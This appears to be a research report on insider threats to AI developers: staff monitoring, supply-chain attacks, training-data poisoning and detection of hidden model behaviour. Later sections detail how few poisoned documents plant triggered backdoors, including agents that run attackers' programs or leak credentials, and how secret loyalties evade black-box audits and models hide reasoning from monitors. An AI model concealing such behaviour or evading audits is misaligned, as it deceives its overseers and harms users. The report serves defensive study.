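If each fortnight gave an independent one-in-four chance of discovery, the mean detection time would be about eight weeks. That is probably too optimistic, because the people Facade missed may have used methods it would keep missing. The test also assumed that analysts would recognize every attacker they investigated, and volunteers were told to look outside their own area, which is the kind of activity Facade detects best. With only 15 volunteers, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 50%.

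This is still better evidence than a score on CERT, because the innocent activity was real. But Google ran the test itself, and outsiders cannot repeat it because the company has released only the code, not the trained model or the employee data.

### Two-person approval

Under two-person approval, an employee can propose a sensitive action, such as changing training code or copying weights, but cannot complete it alone. The system holds the request until a second authorized person has examined it, then records both names. This can prevent harmful actions as well as detect them.

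Two-person approval depends on the second person understanding what they approve. A reviewer can easily see that someone wants to copy an entire model, but may not notice a few misleading examples among 50,000. If the reviewer has a 10% chance of noticing each tampered change, an insider who needs one approval has a 10% chance of being discovered, and an insider who needs ten has about a 65% chance.

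Two colluding employees can defeat a two-person approval rule, and so can an intruder who has stolen both approvers' accounts. Busy colleagues may also approve each other's requests without reading them, in which case the log misleadingly suggests that a second person checked the request.

### Vetting and reporting channels

Pre-employment vetting typically confirms a person's identity, work history and qualifications, and sometimes includes checks of criminal and financial records. It could expose someone who applies under a false identity, but not someone who turns malicious after joining, as most known malicious insiders did. Martin and Mercer caution that many established personnel security practices rest on only limited evidence.

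Employers check current staff for changes in circumstances or behaviour. Osterritter's version of the "critical path" to an insider act begins with personal predispositions, such as earlier rule-breaking, followed by stress and then concerning behaviour. The organization's response comes next, and managers may make matters worse by ignoring the behaviour, investigating it badly or dismissing the person abruptly.

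This sequence may help managers decide when to offer support, but it is a poor detector by itself. If 10% of a company's 5,000 staff have money troubles in a given year, that is 500 people, and nearly all of them are harmless.

A reporting channel lets staff report suspicions confidentially to an investigator, who can compare them with the logs. In ACFE's fraud survey, tips exposed far more cases than automated monitoring. Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers also report whether employees have a confidential way to say that someone is trying to recruit or coerce them. Such a channel could stop an insider before the first unauthorized act. It won't help if the insider is willing and nobody else notices anything suspicious.

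### Action logs for AI agents

A developer can record an AI agent's work in more detail than it could reasonably record a person's. The software that runs the agent can save the agent's instructions, each command it ran, each file it opened, each message it sent and any reasoning it wrote down. Another model or a person can search this record for actions outside the assigned task. The developer should store the log where the agent cannot edit it. Each agent also needs its own account, because otherwise its actions appear under the name of the engineer who started it.

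Even a complete record of an agent's commands does not show why the agent ran them. An agent that writes a weak safety test may have been careless, incapable or acting on a hidden goal, and its written reasoning may not show which. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic accidentally trained Claude Mythos Preview and two other models against their written reasoning, in at least two incidents. Such training could teach a model to leave suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning without changing what it does.

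Monitoring methods designed for people may not work on AI agents. Facade identifies an employee by their managers, meetings and code reviews, and Kantchelian and colleagues say it does not apply to AI agents. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that insider-risk programmes have not yet adapted to AI models. It recommends that the US government evaluate models before deployment and keep evaluating and monitoring them afterwards.

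False alarms are also a problem when monitoring AI agents, because agents can take so many actions. Delaney and colleagues recommend that a developer using AI monitors report what fraction of known bad behaviour the monitors flag and how often they raise false alarms. Without both numbers, outsiders can't tell whether a monitor that rarely raises an alarm is accurate or is missing bad behaviour.

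### RAND's security levels

RAND's report defines five security levels for protecting model weights, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. Each level adds to the measures in the level below it. The first two defend against less capable attackers, and insiders become a main concern at the third.

| Level | Intended to stop | Examples of measures for people and accounts |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Insiders and organized hacking groups | An insider-threat programme; fewer people with access to weights; staff awareness that the company monitors use of weights; attack exercises that include insiders |
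| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | An advanced insider-threat programme; occasional tests of employees' integrity; software that searches the logs for anomalies; hardware protection for the logs |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone; storage on a completely isolated network; security equivalent to that for top-secret information |

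RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for reaching it.

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed more about the higher ones. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a developer cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or impractical.

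The levels cover only the theft of weights. Logging, vetting and limited access would also help against sabotage and subversion, but a developer could meet SL3 and still have no good way to notice an authorized employee writing misleading training data.

### What AI developers say they do

Developers publish relatively little about how they monitor their own staff. Delaney and colleagues recommend insider reporting that they say goes beyond current industry practice, with most of it sent to regulators in confidence.

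In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said sophisticated insiders were outside the scope of ASL-3, one of its security standards, because "defending against such actors requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved" (quoted by Delaney and colleagues).

| Claim | Made by | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Google logs uploads and compares badge scans with login locations | US prosecutors | Evidence at Ding's trial |
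| Facade found three or four of 15 volunteers | Google | Google's own test |
| Sophisticated insiders are beyond the scope of ASL-3 | Anthropic | Anthropic's own statement, against its interest |
| Anthropic checks whether its monitoring catches models that it deliberately trained to misbehave | Anthropic | Anthropic's own risk report |
| OpenAI's safeguards need to withstand malicious people inside the company | OpenAI | A stated aim, not a measured result |
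| Leading developers' security is broadly equivalent to SL3 | *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentator's newsletter | The commentator's judgement |

Outsiders have scrutinized only the first claim in the table, and the monitoring it describes missed Ding's early uploads. The SL3 estimate deserves particular caution. The same newsletter mentions a reported breach in April 2026 in which unauthorized users used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview.

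New laws may not make these claims easier to check. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use and to follow their own plans, but Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for those plans. Another report from RAND outlines stronger options, including government-enforced security standards and an industry body that certifies companies.

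### Privacy, trust and whistleblowing

Heavy monitoring could make insiders harder to find. Osterritter warns that relying only on constraints, surveillance and punishment can worsen the threat, because security depends on employees' goodwill. People who feel the company treats them as suspects may become resentful or stop volunteering information.

A system that records who opened a safety report, and whom they emailed afterwards, can identify a whistleblower who contacted a regulator as easily as an employee who contacted a foreign government. Staff who expect retaliation may not report misconduct, including sabotage by a manager.

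Extra monitoring could delay the detection of an insider if it makes colleagues less likely to expose one. In an invented example, colleagues have a 0.4% chance of exposing an insider each day and software has a separate 0.1% chance, so detection takes 200 days on average. The company then starts reading everyone's messages, which doubles the software's chance to 0.2% but halves the colleagues' chance to 0.2%. The average rises to 250 days. The real effect on AI developers' staff is unknown.

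The usual reply is that a developer can closely monitor a few critical systems without watching everything its staff do. Facade is a partial example. Google excludes personal accounts, general web browsing and private meetings from Facade's data, and explains the method to employees.

Narrow monitoring also reduces false alarms. If only 50 people have access to the weights and both malicious employees are among them, the detector in the earlier example would wrongly flag about 0.5 people instead of 50. Nearly 80% of its flags would then be correct.

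This reply is convincing for weights, because few people need to copy them. It is weaker for training data, which hundreds of employees and contractors may need to write or edit, and for research ideas, which a person can remember. Even so, monitoring the weights, training code and final datasets first would intrude much less on staff privacy than reading everyone's messages, and would give colleagues less reason to stop reporting what they see.

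## Checking software and training data for tampering

Besides watching people and accounts, a developer can check software and training data for tampering, which works even when nobody is under suspicion. Software is easier to check because there is usually an approved version to compare a file with, and the comparison takes seconds. Most training data has no approved version, since the developer collects whatever strangers have written. Tampered software has gone undetected for anywhere from less than an hour to more than a year. There seem to be no comparable figures for poisoned training data, because researchers planted nearly all of the known examples themselves.

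### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

Most AI engineers write in Python and install other people's packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can publish. A careful developer "pins" each package by recording the approved version and the file's hash. If someone later replaces the file, the hashes no longer match and the installer rejects it. Pinning doesn't help if the file was already malicious when the developer recorded its hash.

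A digital signature shows who vouched for a file. The publisher uses a private key to sign the file's hash, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone who alters the file can't produce a valid signature for it without the private key. However, a dishonest publisher or someone who has stolen the key can sign an altered file.

A signature doesn't reveal tampering that happens while a machine turns human-readable source code into a finished program, which people mostly can't read. Reproducible builds address this by having two or more parties build the program separately from the same source code and compare the results, which should be identical. If one of the machines has inserted something, the files will differ. But malicious code in the source itself will appear in every copy, so the comparison won't detect it.

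A provenance record identifies the source code, machine and process that produced a file. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry standard for these records. Its first build level requires only that the record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign the record, and the third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key inaccessible to those builds.

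Developers can sign AI models in much the same way. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool in 2025 that hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. Checking the signature would reveal whether someone had swapped the weights after signing. Checking how the model got those weights is much harder, because repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same result. Banerjee and Aarne suggest research into repeatable training runs and saving a snapshot at every training step, but warn that storage would be a major bottleneck. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving its weights at each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes.

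These methods show that a file is the approved one, but not that the person who approved it was honest. The next check detects tampering that happens after approval, perhaps within seconds, but tampering before approval can pass every later check indefinitely.

### How long compromised packages went unnoticed

The attack on XZ Utils, a free compression program included in most versions of Linux, is the closest case to one by a patient insider. A contributor using the name Jia Tan first sent the project a patch in October 2021, did useful work for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor that could give an outsider control of a computer. On 29 March, 34 days later, Microsoft engineer Andres Freund announced that he had found the backdoor. He had been investigating why logins on a test machine took about half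 a second longer than usual.

If Jia Tan joined the XZ Utils project to plant the backdoor, the deception lasted 882 days from the first patch. For most of that time, Jia Tan was doing work that the project had knowingly accepted, so the 34 days from the first backdoored release to the backdoor's discovery are a better estimate of detection time. Checking the release's signature would not have revealed the backdoor, because Jia Tan was authorized to publish the release and signed it with a valid key.

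Part of the backdoor was in binary test files, which people can't easily read. For this reason, PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) advises projects not to accept such files. Another part was in the released package but not in the public code repository. Comparing the two would have revealed the difference, but harmless differences of this kind were common.

The attack on SolarWinds lasted much longer. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program for managing computer networks. Intruders were in the company's systems by 4 September 2019. They first added harmless code to an Orion release to test their method. In February 2020 they installed a tool on the build machines to swap in a malicious source file during compilation. From 26 March, customers could download the compromised software, which was signed with SolarWinds's genuine certificate. FireEye, a security company and SolarWinds customer,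 found the backdoor while investigating a break-in to its own systems and told SolarWinds on 12 December.

Detection therefore took at least 465 days from the break-in, or 261 from the first malicious release. A separate build from the same source code would probably have exposed the swap, perhaps as early as the harmless test. Inspecting the build machines later might have missed it, because the intruders removed their tool in June 2020.

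An attack in December 2022 was aimed more directly at AI developers. Someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a library widely used to train models. Anyone who installed PyTorch's nightly test version on Linux in the usual way between 25 and 30 December could receive the malicious package, which copied files and login keys. Checking downloads against pinned hashes would have blocked it.

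Ultralytics makes image recognition software. An attack on its Python package caused it to install a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) dates the attack to 4–7 December 2024. Malicious versions were available for more than 12 hours. A developer raised the alarm in a public discussion on Thursday, 5 December, according to TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*.

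This case shows both the value and the limits of provenance records. The attacker tampered with a cache that the project's automated build used, so the first malicious versions came through the genuine process and had valid records. Those records still helped investigators determine that the fault lay in the source code or the build. The attacker then published more versions with an old access token that nobody had revoked. Those versions had no provenance records, which would have been a clear warning if users' installers had checked for them.

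The shortest of these attacks affected LiteLLM, a library that lets a program use models from many developers. In the company's own account, *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) date the first malicious version to 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026 and say that PyPI quarantined it and a second version after about 40 minutes. Willison (2026) gives a looser estimate of "just a few hours" in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*. According to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026), an outside researcher, Callum McMahon, discovered the attack, and people had downloaded a compromised version more than 40,000 times.

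The attackers had obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner that the company ran in its build process without pinning the version. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces malicious releases of another package, telnyx, to the same source. The company found no malicious code in its main code repository, so an engineer who read only the public source code would have missed the attack.

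| Package | First malicious release | Discovery | Time unnoticed after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds Orion | 26 March 2020 | 12 December 2020 | 261 days |
| PyTorch nightly | 25 December 2022 | 30 December 2022 | 5 days |
| XZ Utils | 24 February 2024 | 29 March 2024 | 34 days |
| Ultralytics | 4 December 2024 | 5 December 2024 | About a day |
| LiteLLM | 24 March 2026 | 24 March 2026 | At most about 40 minutes |

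### What the software cases mean for an AI developer

In at least four of these cases, a user or an outside researcher gave the first warning, often by accident. The XZ backdoor slowed logins. The LiteLLM malware had a bug that kept starting new processes until the machine crashed, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*. Trend Micro, which sells security products, argues that without the bug the attackers would still be stealing passwords. This can't be proven, and someone else might have noticed the new file, but the attackers' mistake is a large part of why the time was only 40 minutes.

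The times in the table also end when anyone first discovered the attack, which may be before a particular victim learned of it. An AI developer that installed LiteLLM during those 40 minutes still had to learn of the announcement and work out which of its machines had the malicious version. Until it replaced the stolen credentials, the thieves could keep using them. Detection might take a developer a day if it keeps a good inventory of its software, or months if it does not.

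One simple defence is to wait before installing new versions, which LiteLLM now plans to do. A seven-day wait would have avoided the malicious PyTorch, Ultralytics and LiteLLM releases, if someone else discovered them in the meantime. It would have been too short for XZ or SolarWinds. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so a developer needs a way to make exceptions.

These cases are weaker evidence about an insider who tampers with a developer's private code. LiteLLM has about 3 million downloads a day, so hundreds of people would soon encounter a fault that affects one user in 10,000. An internal training tool may only ever have a few dozen users. Those engineers know the code better than most users of a public package do, but as a group they have far fewer chances to notice a crash or a slow login.

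### Source records and dataset versions

A web page has no approved version to compare it against, but a developer can record where its training data came from and what happened to it afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping the address and collection time of each web page, the name of the model that generated each synthetic example, and a log of every filter and change applied to the data. They also recommend re-hashing datasets regularly and using storage that prevents anyone from overwriting old files.

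A program that re-hashes the stored data every night would find an unapproved change after half a day on average. Someone can then compare the two versions of the dataset to see which examples differ. In the earlier invented case, an engineer's changes went unnoticed for 130 days, until a colleague happened to compare the dataset with a backup. A nightly comparison could have reduced that to about a day, but only if the company had a list of approved changes to check the differences against. An engineer whose job is to rewrite the examples could get false ones approved.

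Records of where training data came from are probably more useful after poisoning is discovered than before, because a page with an accurate record of its origin can still contain poisoned text. If a supplier turns out to have delivered poisoned examples, investigators can use the records to identify which models trained on them.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, argues that developers should keep tamper-proof records of everything that goes into a model. These records would prevent an attacker from adding untracked data, and auditors could use them after training. The note's author suspects that leading developers don't yet keep such records and can't reliably prevent someone from swapping a deployed model for another. Developers publish too little about their data systems for outsiders to check.

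### What filters and duplicate checks remove

Developers already filter web data, mainly to improve its quality. Simple rules discard pages that are very short, repetitive or full of symbols, and a classifier scores the rest for quality. Outlier checks flag documents that are statistically unlike the others, such as strings of random words.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much text planted in web comments would survive the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. They took pages from Common Crawl, replaced real readers' comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the filters, without posting anything on live websites.

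| Stage | Share that passes this stage | Share of all pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

An attacker who chose pages at random would therefore fail more than 99.8% of the time. Getting 250 poisoned documents into the dataset would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. They acknowledge that their estimate may overstate the attacker's chances, because many sites have spam protections that the archived pages don't show.

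Removing duplicates made no difference, probably because the check compared whole documents, and two different pages containing the same comment do not count as duplicates. Having a model rewrite the data, which some developers do to improve it, removed crude poison such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived.

These filters look for bad writing rather than poison. Filters designed to find poison face a different problem, because the amount of poison is unknown. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for multimodal data, such as pictures paired with text, that adjusts how much it removes. In one test, with 20% of the examples poisoned, the filter removed all the poison and almost nothing else, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.2% to 4%. In another, with 25% poisoned, it again removed all the poison but also discarded a third of the clean data. These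 poisoning rates are far higher than an attacker on the open web could expect to achieve, and according to the paper, the filter can miss small amounts of poison.

Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which some poisoned data passed filters that were told what to look for. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Malice in Agentland* that several prominent safeguards failed against poisoned training data for AI agents.

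### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The experiment, by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other organizations, is the source of the 250-document figure mentioned earlier.

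The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They normally used about 20 tokens of data per parameter, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also varied the amount of clean data and ran each set-up three times, training 72 models in total.

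Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's answers with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

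The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet the extra data did not dilute the poison enough to prevent the attack. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues also trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their percentage. When they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

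This is strong evidence against relying on the size of a dataset for protection, but it does not establish that 250 documents would compromise a current frontier model. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, at least 38 times as many as the largest model in the experiment was trained on. Souly and colleagues put the poison directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would first have to get random text past quality filters. They also did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Producing gibberish is simple, and a behaviour that requires judgement, such as adding a subtle flaw to certain programs, may take many more examples to implant.

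### Finding 250 documents by reading

Suppose a dataset of N documents contains k poisoned ones, and reviewers read n documents chosen at random. The probability of finding at least one poisoned document is approximately

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

If 250 of a billion documents are poisoned, someone who reads a million at random has about a 22% chance of encountering at least one of the 250. At one minute per document, reading a million would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. A 95% chance would require reading about 12 million documents.

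A smaller dataset is much easier to check. If 250 of 100,000 documents are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 92% chance of containing at least one of them, and reading the sample at one minute per document takes less than 17 hours. A developer could reasonably do this for a set of example answers used in post-training.

Both figures assume that readers recognize every poisoned document they read. That may be reasonable for random text, but it is much less so for a slightly misleading answer that an insider wrote to look genuine. If readers recognize only one poisoned document in ten, the chance of finding any falls sharply.

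| Documents in the dataset | Documents read | Readers recognize all poison | Readers recognize one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 million | 22% | 2.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 92% | 22% |

A developer would more realistically use a program to scan all billion documents. Suppose it catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. It would flag about 248 poisoned documents and a million clean ones, so only about one flag in 4,000 would be correct. Nobody could investigate every flag, but the developer could discard all the flagged documents and lose only 0.1% of its data. The two or three poisoned documents that remained would probably be too few to plant a backdoor.

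This is effective prevention, but the developer would never learn that someone had tried to poison the model, and the attacker could try again with more documents. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation to show how accurate filters need to be. If a model needs 250 poisoned documents to acquire a backdoor, an attacker has to plant 25,000 when the filter catches 99% of them and 250,000 when it catches 99.9%. The calculation assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch each document, so an attacker who finds a kind of poison that the filter always misses still needs only 250.

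### Whether later training removes the poison

People often argue that later training will overwrite any poison that gets past the filters, and there is some evidence for this. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had introduced the poison.

Graf and colleagues tested a different kind of poison, which made models favour one company over a competitor without any trigger. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training tokens raised the model's preference for the chosen company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points of that increase remained after ordinary post-training on clean conversations. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%, which suggests that larger models are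 safer.

Hu, Hu and colleagues found the opposite in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then turned each into an agent using three stages of clean post-training. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program whenever it encountered the trigger.

When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur naturally, the largest model ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The middle model did so on 51.9% of prompts and the smallest on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest model did so on only 10.5%. Poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

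The two studies' results may differ because of what post-training covers. Ordinary conversations give a model much practice answering without a trigger, which could correct a general bias towards one company. These conversations are unlikely to include an attacker's trigger, so post-training wouldn't correct the model's response to it. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that clean training can teach an agent to use its tools without correcting a false belief it acquired earlier. Neither study tested models close in size to the current leading ones.

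Hu and colleagues also provide some evidence in the developer's favour. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the malicious command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. This figure is uncertain because it comes from a single training run using the rare trigger. Still, it suggests that 250 documents are not always enough, and that training a model to take a harmful action that survives post-training requires considerably more poisoned documents than training it to produce gibberish.

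Adding clean data can strengthen a planted behavior. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), two fine-tuned models rarely showed a planted personality when the poisoned examples were mixed with up to 1,000 clean ones. With 20,000 clean examples of the same kind, they showed it more than 70% of the time when tested with a particular name. General instruction data did not have this effect. A developer therefore can't assume that diluting a suspect dataset makes it safe.

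Later training may well remove a simple bias or a weak backdoor, but current evidence doesn't justify relying on it to remove a trigger. Even when it works, it doesn't reveal who altered the data or whether the same person has access to the next dataset.

### Retraining without a suspect source

A developer that suspects a data source can train one model with it and another without it, then compare them. If only the model trained with the source behaves badly, the source is probably responsible, though the developer should repeat the comparison because training runs also differ by chance. Retraining a frontier model would be extremely expensive, so a developer would probably start with small models.

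A small model trained on a random sample of the data may not reveal poisoning. If a large dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, a random twentieth of it would contain only about 12, and even 100 were too few in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. The small model would probably show no sign of tampering even though the large one was compromised. Keeping all of the suspect source and reducing only the rest of the data would be safer. This is practical when the suspect source is one contractor's examples, but not when it is the whole web.

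The comparison also works only if the developer tests for the right behaviour, which for a backdoor means using the trigger, so retraining is more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. A developer that knows what the bad behaviour is can also search the training data for examples that could have taught it. Banerjee and Aarne consider this more feasible than looking for every possible kind of poison.

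## Finding hidden behaviour in a trained model

If poisoned data gets past a developer's filters, the developer can still look for its effects in the model. Ordinary tests should find a large loss of quality or a consistent bias, but they usually miss a behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances. Researchers have built several tools to search for such behaviours and tried them on models they had tampered with themselves. These tools found some of the planted behaviours but missed others, even when auditors spent weeks looking.

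### Why discovery may have to wait for the finished model

Nobody can test for a behaviour before the model has learned it. Hu and colleagues, for example, poisoned pre-training data so that an agent would run an attacker's program. A model doesn't work as an agent until post-training teaches it to use tools, so a test straight after pre-training would probably have shown little. Results from the middle of training may also go out of date, because later training can weaken or strengthen a planted behaviour.

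Developers can test checkpoints during training, which should catch crude damage early. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker who disables part of a model by setting weights to zero leaves the zeros as evidence. Poisoned data leaves no such mark, since training on any data changes the weights.

### What ordinary evaluations reveal

Developers usually test a model with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and with safety evaluations, which check how it handles dangerous or sensitive requests.

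| Problem | Example | What ordinary evaluations show |
|---|---|---|
| General loss of quality | The model is worse at mathematics and coding | Lower scores, if the loss is large enough |
| Consistent bias | It favours one government in most political answers | A pattern across many answers |
| Triggered backdoor | It writes insecure code when the prompt mentions a certain year | Usually nothing, unless a test contains the trigger |
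| Secret loyalty | It helps a certain politician when a suitable occasion arises | A pattern if the loyalty is broad, usually nothing if it is narrow |

Small losses of quality are hard to detect. If a model answers 80% of a 1,000-question benchmark correctly, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the benchmark would not reliably show a loss of one point.

A developer can measure a small bias by asking the model more questions. Suppose a clean model recommends each of two companies half the time, and a tampered one recommends the first company 52% of the time. About 4,900 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This takes little compute, but someone has to think of comparing those two companies. Banerjee and Aarne add that people disagree about what a neutral answer to a political question would be, so evaluators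 might find a bias and still argue about whether it is a fault.

Guessing a backdoor's trigger may be hopeless. If the trigger is a string of 12 lower-case letters, there are about 95 million billion possibilities, and trying a million a second would take about 3,000 years. Everyday triggers, such as dates, are easier to guess. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that also sends out login credentials, but only when the system date is in 2026. An auditor could find this by setting the clock to different years. If the backdoor also required a particular company's name, the auditor would have to guess both at once.

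A secret loyalty may have no trigger for testers to guess. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that a backdoor's designer chooses the harmful act in advance, whereas a model with a secret loyalty decides for itself how to serve the goal its designer gave it. A capable enough model could also consider the risk of being caught and behave well whenever it seemed to be under test.

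### Questioning the model

An auditor with no particular trigger in mind can use several black-box methods. One is to ask the model about sensitive subjects in many different ways, collect several answers to each question because they vary, and compare them with a clean model's answers. If the model denies having a hidden aim, the auditor can write the first few words of its answer and have it continue, a technique called prefilling. The auditor can also have the model write the user's side of the conversation, which may resemble the conversations it trained on.

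Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested these methods on models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They used 60,237 invented conversations to train the models to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, if the user already held extreme views and the act would benefit a certain politician. The models did this in about 70% of conversations that met both conditions, and almost never when the politician or the user's views were different.

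Auditors who knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty did not find it, and neither did those who also knew the circumstances that activated it. Their 3,150 attempts across four variants of the 7-billion-parameter model all failed, so more questions of the same kind would probably not have helped. When auditors knew the politician's name, no technique worked in more than 17% of attempts.

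Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an open-source program in which one model questions another over many turns. Petri could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from untouched ones until it had both the politician's name and the circumstances that activated the loyalty. Even then, the smallest untouched model gave answers that looked loyal in 14 of its 20 audits.

Lamerton and Roger's results show that Forethought's January 2026 research note was too optimistic about detecting narrow secret loyalties. Forethought judged that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today, which may be right for one that affects many kinds of answer.

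*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests testing for one possible beneficiary at a time, since only a limited number of governments, companies and powerful people could plausibly arrange a secret loyalty. The number of audits depends on whether the auditor must also guess the circumstances in which the model acts on that loyalty. At 20 automated audits per combination, 200 beneficiaries and 50 sets of circumstances would require 200,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical and recommend starting with the most likely candidates.

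### Sleeper agents and the first probes

Much of the research on hidden behaviour builds on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to be helpful during evaluation but harmful in another context, such as when the prompt gave a particular year. Safety training did not remove these backdoors, and training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour could teach them to hide it better. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), such models pass standard safety evaluations.

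Later in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a promising way to detect these models, using probes on their activations. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model produces while it processes a prompt. To make a simple probe, researchers run two contrasting sets of prompts through the model, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other:

d = mean activations for set A − mean activations for set B

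The probe's score for a new prompt with activations h is the dot product d · h. A high score means the model's internal state is more like its state for set A.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that these probes achieved an AUROC above 99%. This means that, given a randomly chosen case where the model was about to misbehave and another where it wasn't, the probe scored the first higher more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes used generic contrasts that contained no information about the trigger, which matters because a real auditor would not know the trigger.

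However, these probes detect when a model is about to misbehave, and a backdoored model is in that state only when the trigger is present. They are therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use than for auditing it before release. If nobody used the trigger for a year, even a perfect probe of this kind would not detect the backdoor in that time.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Other methods work backwards from the model to the trigger. Neural Cleanse, an early example, is for models that sort inputs into categories, such as types of road sign. For each category, it searches for the smallest change to the inputs that makes the model put them all in that category. If one category needs a far smaller change than the rest, someone may have planted a trigger for it. This works for ten or a hundred categories, but a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could write 10⁵⁰ different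 ten-token answers, far too many to check.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a programme on backdoor detection, in 2019 and started it in 2020. Teams from universities and companies built detectors, and evaluators tested them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches.

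Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has reference models, but in large models the traces become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion, the programme's name for reconstructing triggers, takes much more computing. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

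They are much less hopeful about large language models. In their view, these models make traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be as subtle as an abstract idea. They also found that detectors for one kind of AI often failed on another, and that nobody can yet be certain that a backdoor has been completely removed.

The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are faults that work like backdoors although nobody planted them. For example, a model might learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker could exploit that association. Reconstructing a trigger therefore does not prove that someone tampered with the model.

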